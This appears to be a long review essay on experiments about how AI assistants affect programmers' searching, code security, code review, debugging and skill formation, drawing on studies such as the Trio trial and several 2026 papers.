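In another experiment, which Melumad describes in an essay for ScienceAlert, participants used a version of GPT that supplied live web links alongside its summaries. Once they had the summary, they showed little interest in the original pages, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who had used Google. This suggests that engineers need to open the sources to get the benefit of reading them, and that links beside an answer may not be enough to make them do so.

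How far this applies to engineers depends on how well written advice measures understanding. Someone who has just read a polished summary may understand it well but see little point in writing at length. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and people with something at stake might have explored the topic more deeply. An engineer has to make the program work, which forces her to engage with an answer in a way that writing to an imaginary friend does not.

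*More polished, not necessarily more learned* summarizes an experiment in which people who researched a question with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but engaged with the material in less depth. This is consistent with Melumad and Yun's results. Both experiments make it more plausible that searching has some value as practice, beyond catching errors. Neither shows that the searchers could later solve a problem on their own. Researchers tested that more directly in a trial where programmers learned the Python library Trio.

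### Trials with newer models

GPT-3.5 answered from what it had learned in training. Current assistants can search the web and cite what they find, which should make their answers more accurate and easier to check. Trials comparing these assistants with ordinary search seem to be rare, especially trials with working engineers.

One exception, though not about programming, is *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 96 vocational students to use GPT-5.3, Bing without AI summaries, or both. The students had to resolve a problem about after-sales rules in online shopping from conflicting or incomplete information, then a second problem of the same type with the same tools. The researchers told all the students to check relevant claims, and recorded their eye movements and screens.

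| | GPT-5.3 only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on first problem | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Score on second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Time for both problems (min) | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Tried to compare sources | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Outside web pages opened | Not allowed | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Trust in the tool (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

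The scores of the AI-only and Bing-only groups did not differ significantly on either problem. Students with both tools scored higher than the AI-only group on both problems, and higher than the Bing-only group on the second.

The AI-only students also compared sources far less often, partly because the experiment barred them from opening outside pages. For these students, Ma and colleagues counted asking ChatGPT for a second source as an attempt to compare. Comparing the students who had only Bing with those who had both tools is a better test, since both groups could browse freely. The two groups opened about the same number of outside pages, so having an AI answer available did not stop students from looking elsewhere.

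This seems to contradict Melumad and Yun's experiment with links, in which people who had a summary took little interest in the sources. The most likely explanation is that Ma and colleagues told everyone to check. Their result suggests that people will still use search alongside a good model when checking is part of the job, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people would do so unprompted. Students who compared sources also did better on the second problem, even after the researchers controlled for which tools the students had, but careful students may be more likely both to compare sources and to do well.

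Opening pages may not help much if people have already settled on the AI's answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching with a chatbot. Although 87% used at least one fact-checking tool during the experiment, over-reliance persisted. Some participants used the chatbot itself for verification instead of looking for agreement between independent sources. Opening more pages outside the chatbot did not predict greater accuracy.

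### From a short task to a working week

Planting errors in a tool's answers lets researchers measure over-reliance without waiting weeks for a good model to make a mistake, and they know exactly which answers are wrong. If they also assign participants at random, they can show that the tool caused people to accept errors they would otherwise have caught. These experiments don't measure how often that happens at work, because the researchers chose how often the tool would fail.

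The problem could be better or worse in daily work. An engineer who uses the same assistant for months may learn which kinds of question it gets wrong, whereas the people choosing cars had only five tasks in which to learn this. She also knows her own system, and a crash often reveals a bad answer. On the other hand, participants in an experiment know they are being watched, and may be more careful than an engineer on her fortieth routine question of the week. The wrong answers that matter most to her also cause no crash, and their effects may not appear until long after a 30-minute session would have ended. The sessions were also too short for anyone to lose a skill.

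Short tasks also fix the number of questions. In the car experiment, people with the AI tool averaged 1.9 queries per task and the searchers averaged 2.5, but everyone had the same five choices to make. At work, an engineer who gets answers in half the time can ask questions she would once have skipped. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Search* that earlier research relied mainly on controlled experiments and data from individual platforms. They studied everyday web use, and their findings were consistent with AI users exploring more of the web. People may search less for each question and still look at more of the web overall.

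## Experiments on whether programmers catch errors in AI-written code

When AI-written code leaves a flaw in a program, the engineer may have checked the code less closely than she would have checked other code. The AI may also have written worse code than she would have written or found without it, which means a higher p in the cost model. Or she may have read the code carefully and been unable to see the flaw, which means a lower d. We can't tell these explanations apart with an experiment that only counts flaws in finished programs.

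### Copying code before AI

Where developers looked things up affected the security of their code before they had AI assistants. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) studied this in a laboratory with 54 Android developers, most of them students. One group could consult only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow, a third only two books, and a fourth anything they liked. Each of the four tasks had a secure solution and an insecure one that also worked. For example, when storing a user's password on the phone, a developer could keep it private to the app or leave it where other apps could read it. The researchers made sure every resource contained a secure solution and didn't mention security when they introduced the tasks.

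| Resource | Working and secure solutions | Working but insecure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 18 | 17 |
| Official documentation | 18 | 3 |
| Books | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 19 | 10 |

Stack Overflow users produced working code for 67% of their tasks, compared with 40% for documentation users. But each group produced 18 solutions that were also secure, so the Stack Overflow group's lead came entirely from insecure code.

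The Stack Overflow users searched more than the documentation users, averaging 23 queries and 53 pages opened, against 15 queries and 35 pages. Developers who could choose their sources spent time reading the documentation, but as the deadline approached they often pasted in a snippet from Stack Overflow. The 14 professionals finished slightly more tasks than the students, but their code was no more secure.

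Most of the time, participants didn't mention security when they thought aloud. On the password task, 16 people mentioned it, and the seven of them who got their code working all stored the password securely. Others might have done the same if they had thought about security, although people who think about it probably also know more about it.

The same kind of code also reached the public in Android apps. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million apps for security-related code that matched snippets on Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure snippet. The researchers couldn't tell from the matches whether developers had read the code before using it.

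In one study, pasting in early AI code without checking it was about as risky as pasting in code from Stack Overflow. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, gave GPT-3.5 security-related questions from Stack Overflow and ran a vulnerability scanner on 108 pairs of answers. The scanner reported 248 vulnerabilities in the AI's code and 302 in the Stack Overflow code, but a similar number of snippets had at least one vulnerability (87 and 83, respectively).

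### Security tasks with an early assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known warning about assistants and security. The researchers recruited 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. Both groups could search the web.

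| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

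In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../private" passes that check but leads outside the folder, because ".." means "go up one level". Participants who handled this correctly either already knew about the problem or learned about it on the web, and the researchers suggest that people with the assistant may have been less likely to search. In the signing task, the assistant's code often used libraries whose own documentation includes a warning that they are insecure, which participants could have seen if they had opened it.

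Looking less doesn't explain every failure, though. One participant received signing code that worked but was insecure, wrote tests for it, and submitted it when the tests passed. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so they could not have revealed the flaw.

On all five tasks, people with the assistant were more confident on average that their answers were secure than people without it. Within the assistant group, those who trusted it less did better. In the folder task, people with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for people with insecure answers. However, only about four people in the group answered that task securely, and only one answered the signing task securely.

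It is also unclear whether distrust made people check the assistant's code, because people who know about security may both distrust an assistant and write better code. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for those without it. Across the tasks, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written, so the people who got secure results had usually changed its code.

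### Two trials published in 2026

Even in the Codex period, results varied. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. In one, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. In the other, with 25 students and professionals, access to Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the harder problems.

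Jost and colleagues then ran a larger trial of their own. They recruited developers through the freelance site Upwork and had them build the registration, login and link-saving functions of a web application. One group worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, and gave each working program a security score out of five based on common flaws. The average score was higher with free Gemini (2.07) and paid Gemini (2.26) than without AI (1.81), but the differences were not statistically significant.

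Gemini users avoided some security flaws more often than programmers without AI, but not others. About 40% of programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with Gemini. But around 95% of programs in both conditions were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a user's browser send a request the user never intended. One possible reason is that storing a password is part of building any login page, so a developer who asks for one may get secure storage without asking for it. Protection against forged requests is easier to leave out because the page works without it.

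Developers with more years of programming wrote somewhat more secure code, but security experience didn't clearly help. Among those with the paid version, the 19 people without security experience scored 2.68 on average, and the 31 with it scored 2.00. The groups are small, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, those without security experience may have benefited from leaving more to Gemini. One participant admitted to trusting the code without knowing enough to tell whether it was insecure.

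The trial has two weaknesses. Of the 189 people who finished, the researchers excluded 30 for breaking the rules about which tools to use, and removing people after random assignment can make groups less comparable. The developers also worked remotely, so the researchers saw their code but not how they had checked it.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 44 professional developers as they worked on two Java tasks, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let an application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's permission.

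With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the harder program working, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes. But nobody in either group wrote a fully secure program for either task. On the easier task, everyone left out the check that the server's certificate carries the right server name. Without that check, an attacker with a valid certificate for some other server could intercept the connection.

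Every program failed the overall security test, so that test could not show whether Copilot made the code more or less secure. Individual flaws were about as common with Copilot as without it. On the easier task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version, compared with 19 of the 22 without it.

The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but only two of the 44 deliberately raised it with Copilot. Few recognized that their work was insecure. On the harder task, two people with Copilot and five without it said so.

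Mousavi and colleagues also tested what would have happened if more people had asked Copilot for secure code, by adding a request to improve the code using security best practices to 38 saved conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 problems with the encryption version and 42% of the missing server-name checks, but on the Gmail task its responses didn't mention three of the missing protections. A developer could have fixed some of the flaws by adding that request, but would have needed to know about the others already or read the guidance on how the permissions involved work.

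| | Perry and colleagues | Jost and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students | 159, mostly working developers | 44 professionals |
| AI | Codex | Gemini, free or paid | Copilot with GPT-4o |
| Work | Five short functions | Part of a web application | Two Java security tasks |
| Security with AI | Lower on four of five tasks | Slightly higher, not significant | No significant difference |

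The change of model probably explains much of the difference between the early result and the later ones. Participants with Codex were more likely than those without it to submit trivial ciphers, whereas people with Gemini were less likely to store passwords insecurely. But the tasks also changed, from short functions with pitfalls where Codex made mistakes to tasks that needed protections nearly everyone forgot. Professional experience seems a less likely explanation, since the professionals in the Java trial overlooked serious flaws with and without AI.

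The two later trials therefore give no reason to think that an assistant still makes code less secure overall, and both used models much weaker than today's. But the trials don't show that people check as carefully as they used to, because better code can offset less checking in the finished program, as in the cost model.

### Whether programmers read AI-written code less

Eye trackers can directly measure how long programmers look at code. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) tracked the eye movements of 15 students as they wrote a Minesweeper game in Python. Each student spent 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner, typing for half of the partner session and watching the partner type for the other half. The students looked at each word or symbol of code for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, 696 when typing with a partner, and 664 when watching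 the partner type.

Independent raters found the code about equally readable in all three conditions, so easier code doesn't seem to be the reason. But the students produced more code with Copilot, an average of 19 lines, compared with 15 when they watched a partner type and 11 when they did the typing. With more to read in the same amount of time, they may have paid less attention to each line without reading less overall. Al Madi did not measure how many errors they caught.

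Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, studied what programmers said while they worked. At Saarland University in Germany, six pairs of students and seven students working alone with Copilot spent 45 minutes adding functions to a password manager. Those working alone thought aloud. The researchers divided the talk into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and noted how each ended. Some ended with the person understanding the point, and others with the person accepting a contribution without fully understanding it, which the researchers called trust.

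Episodes with Copilot ended in trust more than twice as often as episodes between two humans. The human pairs had more episodes per session, 35 compared with 18 for Copilot. But they lost track of the original question in about one episode in eight, which almost never happened with Copilot. Copilot also reminded some students of steps they might have forgotten, such as saving their changes to the database.

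In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, whose team made the comparison, attributes the uncritical acceptance to a degree of complacency. The tool's design may also have contributed. Copilot ran on Codex and mainly offered completions, so students had no easy way to ask about a suggestion they didn't understand, while those with a human partner could ask why. Current assistants explain their code on request. The researchers counted an episode as trust whether or not the suggestion was right, so their result describes how people accepted code, not how many errors they let through.

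### When researchers know where the errors are

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, chose prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes and collected three Java programs with 12 bugs in total. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair the programs, and told half of them that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized this.

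Participants who knew the code was AI-written fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for those who didn't. The group that knew also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. The difference in bugs fixed is only just significant (p = 0.042), but it goes against the idea that people automatically relax when they know a machine wrote something. The setting probably matters, because these participants had the job of finding faults, whereas the Saarland students were trying to write a program with Copilot's help.

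Even those who knew left more than four in ten bugs unfixed. Checking the code was their whole task, so looking less carefully probably doesn't explain this. Some may have run out of time, as they had 20 minutes for each program, or noticed a bug and been unable to repair it. They also couldn't use the internet. Still, the result shows that people can miss many errors even when they are trying to catch them. Some of the errors weren't subtle. In a program about a zoo, Copilot had given the lion feathers, a mistake that a current model would be unlikely to make.

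*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined a different use of AI, helping with code review. In a code review, a programmer reads someone else's code and points out problems before it goes into use. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 experienced developers review the programs either with no help, starting from a review by GPT-4, or starting from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-written. Reviewers saw the same programs in all three conditions, so differences in the code cannot explain differences in the results.

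| | No AI | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers with GPT-4's help found no more of the planted problems than people working alone did. They reported about four more problems each, but the extra ones were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6.

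Reviewers who were given GPT-4's review ended up with 50% of the planted problems, about the same as people without help. GPT-4's review had already listed 42% on average, so the reviewers added few of their own. If they had searched as hard as people without help, they would have ended up with about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58) if GPT-4's finds were unrelated to theirs, or 50% if GPT-4 had found only problems they would have caught anyway. Any drop in their own searching therefore lost them between zero and about 21 percentage points. The loss was probably more than zero, because reviewers with an AI review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those without one covered a wider range.

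The clearest sign of omission errors in these experiments is that GPT-4's comments changed where reviewers looked. GPT-4 failed to flag a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16, and a reviewer who looked mainly at the code GPT-4 commented on could easily miss it too. Laziness doesn't explain the change, because reviewers with AI comments took about as long as people working alone. They had to read the comments and check them against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own.

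Reviewers given the complete list kept almost all of its comments, but those comments were correct, so this doesn't show whether the reviewers would also have accepted false ones.

AI reviewers have improved much since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that humans later confirmed. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The best agent also caught 64.2% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed and that were found only after the change was merged.

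The agents did much worse on private code from one large company, where spotting a bug more often depended on knowing the rest of the project. An engineer on that project has this knowledge, but if she behaves like the reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments, she will spend most of her time on the lines the agent has already flagged.

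## Experiments on reading error messages and learning to debug

An engineer debugging a failed program has more information than a code reviewer looking for bugs before it fails, because most programs print error output that shows where they stopped. Working back from that output to the cause is a large part of debugging, and an assistant can easily do this for the engineer.

### What a stack trace tells a skilled reader

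Suppose the service that handles login tokens crashes again, and Python prints this (shortened):

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "server.py", line 48, in handle_request
    if is_expired(token):
  File "auth.py", line 22, in is_expired
    return token.expires_at < datetime.now(timezone.utc)
TypeError: '<' not supported between instances of 'NoneType' and 'datetime.datetime'
```

An experienced engineer starts at the bottom of the error message. The last line gives the type of error, a TypeError, which means the program used a value of the wrong type. Here it tried to check whether None, which Python uses for a missing value, comes before a date. The failing line, line 22 of auth.py, appears just above and checks whether the token has expired. The lines at the top show that the program called is_expired while handling a request. The engineer concludes within seconds that this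 token has no expiry time.

She now knows where the program failed, but the bug may be elsewhere. Suppose the code that issues password-reset tokens never sets an expiry time. That code finished running yesterday, so it isn't in the trace. An engineer who looks only at line 22 might add a check that treats tokens with no expiry time as valid. The crash would stop, but every password-reset link would work forever. A skilled reader asks where the None came from and searches for the code that creates tokens.

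### How programmers read error messages without AI

Many programmers stop an error from appearing without fixing its underlying cause. In *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, Barik, Smith and colleagues (2017) tracked the eye movements of 56 people from university software engineering courses, who had worked as developers for 1.4 years on average. Participants had up to five minutes to fix each of ten compiler errors in a Java library, without using the web. Compiler errors appear before a program runs, so they don't include a stack trace. The researchers chose kinds of error that Google's developers had spent a lot of time on.

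Participants did read the messages. Depending on the task, 13% to 25% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) fell on error messages, which is a lot for text that is often a single sentence. The average fixation lasted 419 milliseconds on messages and 394 on code. Earlier research found an average of about 275 milliseconds for people silently reading English, and longer fixations usually mean the text is harder to read.

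People who kept rereading an error message were less likely to fix the error correctly, but rereading accounted for only a small part of the difference between success and failure (R² = 0.16). Rereading may also be a result of being stuck, since someone who is stuck for any reason will probably look at the message again. The result is therefore weak evidence that better wording would help.

Two of the tasks show how an error message can lead people away from the fault. In one, the researchers had misspelled the method name "subList" as "sublist". A note in the code marked the method as replacing an inherited one, and the compiler reported an error because no inherited method had the misspelled name. Only two of 55 people corrected the spelling. Another 47 removed the error without fixing the fault, either by deleting the note or by adding an empty "sublist" method to the parent class, and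 six ran out of time. In the other task, the researchers had deleted a method from a parent class, and the compiler reported errors in the two classes that depended on it. One of 54 people restored the method to the parent class, while 49 added it to both dependent classes.

Haste doesn't seem to explain these mistakes, because wrong fixes took 20 seconds longer on average than correct ones. The participants were working in an unfamiliar library, and engineers who knew the code would probably have done better. Even so, as with web searches, the fair comparison for AI users is how people actually debugged before they had AI.

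### Error messages rewritten by AI

Clear explanations of error messages can help students debug, but in one experiment GPT-4's explanations often didn't. Santos and Becker (2024) gave 106 students six bugs in C programs and compared the compiler's own messages with explanations written by GPT-4 and explanations written by hand. Students fixed the bug faster with GPT-4's explanation than with the compiler's message in only one of the six tasks. The handwritten explanations did better than both, on objective measures and in the students' own ratings.

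In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked 103 people to repair one short Python program each, in up to three attempts. Some saw Python's standard error message. Others saw a rewrite by a small Llama model, either a brief one that pointed toward a repair or a longer one that explained the likely cause. People rated the brief rewrites in particular as easier to read and less demanding.

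| Message | Fixed the program | Average time to a correct fix (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 of 35 (60%) | 6.9 |
| Brief rewrite | 25 of 35 (71%) | 5.4 |
| Longer rewrite | 24 of 33 (73%) | 7.1 |

None of the differences in fix rate, time or number of attempts was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Across both kinds of rewritten message, 72% of people fixed the program, 12 percentage points more than with the standard message. Detecting a gain of that size reliably would take about 240 people in each group.

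Much of the gain came from one program, where the standard message pointed to the wrong line and the rewrites identified the right one. Three of nine people fixed it with the standard message, compared with 11 of 17 with a rewrite. On the other three programs, the success rates were 69% with the standard message and 75% with a rewrite. These groups are very small, but the results fit what happened with the misspelled method. An explanation is most useful when it directs the reader to the fault, which a misleading message won't do even if it is reworded to sound friendlier.

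Larger trials with beginners are more favourable. In *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, Wang, Mitchell and Piech (2024) randomly assigned 8,762 students in an online programming course to different kinds of error message, and found GPT's the most helpful. Moraru and colleagues note that students who received GPT's messages repeated failed runs less often and needed fewer extra attempts. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarizes Pankiewicz and Baker's trial of 248 students, in which those who received GPT-4o's feedback as well as the compiler's messages resolved errors faster. Both trials followed students through many errors in a real course, so they could detect modest effects that a single bug would not reveal.

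Current assistants are far better at locating faults than these models were. They also usually supply the fix, so the programmer may never read the error message.

### The Trio trial

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what developers learn when an AI assistant can fix their errors for them. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous programming lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior.

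Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could and paid a flat $150. Participants then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code.

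The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but with 26 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true gap of about 4 to 27 percentage points.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four people without AI ran out of time. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up the time the assistant might have saved them.

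The largest gap was on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI encountered more errors and had to resolve them on their own. The median number of errors was three without AI and one with it. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had the assistant.

Some of these errors were typing mistakes that taught participants little. Others required them to understand how Trio works. In asynchronous Python, calling a function does not run it until the programmer also writes "await". Participants who forgot "await" saw a warning that the function was "never awaited", and those who passed Trio the result of a call instead of the function itself got a TypeError. Participants without AI ran into many more errors of this kind, and the quiz tested the ideas behind them.

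The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not test it separately. They had not planned to compare results by question type, and they did not randomize how many errors people encountered. People without the assistant also spent more time writing code, which may have taught them something even when they encountered no errors.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

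| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
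| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33% and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, so half of the AI users did about as well as people without AI. The four who kept sending their code back for debugging had the lowest scores and were the slowest. An engineer who pastes in one stack trace after another is doing roughly the same thing, so this is the most worrying result for her, although it is based on only four people.

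The people who asked the assistant only about concepts hit many errors and resolved them on their own. They took about as long as those who gradually handed the work over to the assistant, but scored 30 percentage points higher. Those who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't show that anyone can protect their skills by asking for explanations. Those who already understood asynchronous programming may have been both better able to ask about concepts and likely to score well anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of the differences between them. Anthropic also makes no causal claim about the patterns in its account.

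### From one quiz to lasting skill

Nobody in the trial had Trio skills beforehand, so it shows that people learned less about a new tool when they had an assistant. It didn't test whether engineers who could already debug would get worse at it. Learning less still matters because engineers keep having to learn new libraries. An engineer who learned five of them this way might struggle to debug any of them, even without forgetting anything.

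Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. The gap might shrink over the following weeks if everyone forgot most of what they had learned, or if the AI group caught up by using the library. It might also grow if people remember an error they struggled with longer than an explanation they read. Participants had little reason to care about Trio beyond that day, whereas an engineer who has to maintain a Trio program has months to learn what they missed. Some AI users said afterwards that they felt "lazy" and wished they had paid closer attention.

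The two groups were also not perfectly matched. On a short test of asynchronous programming before the tasks, six people in the group without AI got full marks, compared with three in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how quickly people completed a warm-up exercise, and the gap barely changed, but they don't report adjusting for scores on the test.

A pilot with 20 people gives some support to the main trial's result. The AI group again scored lower on the quiz, and the gap, measured in standard deviations, was more than twice as large. This time the AI group was also clearly faster, partly because people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin gave syntax hints in the main trial to avoid this. On the platform they used for two earlier pilots, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI when they were not supposed to, which makes experiments like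 this one hard to repeat.

### Tests after a delay

Longer experiments have mostly involved students. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 computer science students solved three problems in C, using either ChatGPT-4.5 or Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users' code scored higher, 89% against 69%. But when both groups answered questions about the work from memory, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the Google users 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

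Both groups had forgotten little, and about the same amount, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with. They had also spent less time on the problems, about 16 minutes compared with 24. Two days later, 41% of them could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the Google users. Engineers rarely need to recite their code, though, and the quiz did not ask anyone to find a bug. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI help made no significant difference to retention, either immediately or a week later.

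Results over longer periods conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without it. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of it remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

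How people use the assistant could explain part of the disagreement. *AI Meets the Classroom*, a 2024 paper on learning Python, found that students learned less when they used a model as a substitute for their own work. But people who ask for explanations may differ from people who don't, so this finding has the same weakness as the patterns in the Trio trial.

Other experiments have taken AI away after a single session. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people practised logic puzzles. Their scores rose by 1.95 points without AI and by 1.32 with cheap AI help, but the evidence for a difference was weak. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people worked out the root cause of a problem, some with AI, and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly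 better. This task is closer to debugging than a logic puzzle is, but the questions were about the problem people had just worked on. Diagnosing a new fault would have been a harder test.

Persistence may matter as much as knowledge in debugging, because much of the work is carrying on after an idea has failed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 349 people solved 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and then three without it, while 318 others had no AI at any point. The people who had used AI were more likely to give up on the last three problems and did worse on them. Solving fractions is very different from reading stack traces, however, and because the effect appeared within one session, it may reflect frustration at losing a tool more than any loss of ability.

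### Trials with agents

Agents could widen the gap because they run the program, read the error output and try again without involving anyone. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin expected the effect to be larger with agents than with the chat assistant in their study.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students a coding task involving a web version of an unusual form of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The students did not know they would later be asked about their code.

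The agent users finished sooner, and their programs met more of the requirements. But they did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. One agent user said, "I didn't have to think at all." All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users did only slightly better than the others, even though they started from better programs.

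Among students whose programs were equally good at the start, the agent users did worse at adding features. This comparison may be skewed, because a student who gets a program working with only a basic chatbot is probably a stronger programmer than one who does so with an agent.

Seven agent users accepted edits file by file at least some of the time and averaged 78% on the questions. Six others accepted edits by simply sending the next request and averaged 62%. The more careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, but even they scored below the chatbot group's average. People may learn less from reading an agent's changes than from writing the code.

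*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) comes closer to testing debugging. In the experiment, 78 novices built a program in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Some used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, some had to explain its code before they could add it, and some had no AI. The two AI groups produced programs that worked equally well. They then had 30 minutes to repair a program without AI, and 77% of the unrestricted users failed, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code.

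Participants were randomly assigned to explain the code or not, so this is better evidence than the Trio patterns that engaging with AI-written code preserves some ability to repair it. But the participants could barely program at the start, and no trial here followed experienced engineers for months to see whether their skills fade. The results are evidence about how beginners learn and how well people know the code they have just produced. That working engineers lose their skill is still a reasonable guess, and the cost model's feedback loop, in which weaker skill makes checking less worthwhile, depends on it.

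### Whether anyone still needs to debug by hand

Perhaps some of this skill no longer matters. Few engineers can read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and most never need to. If an agent can read a stack trace, find the fault and test a fix faster than a person, an engineer who never learned to interpret a TypeError may be no worse off.

That argument is probably right for much routine debugging. A missing bracket or a misspelled variable has one sensible fix, and rerunning the code shows whether it worked. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. Engineers will sometimes have to work without an agent, during an outage or on confidential code, but an employer could reasonably decide that this happens too rarely to justify regular practice for everyone.

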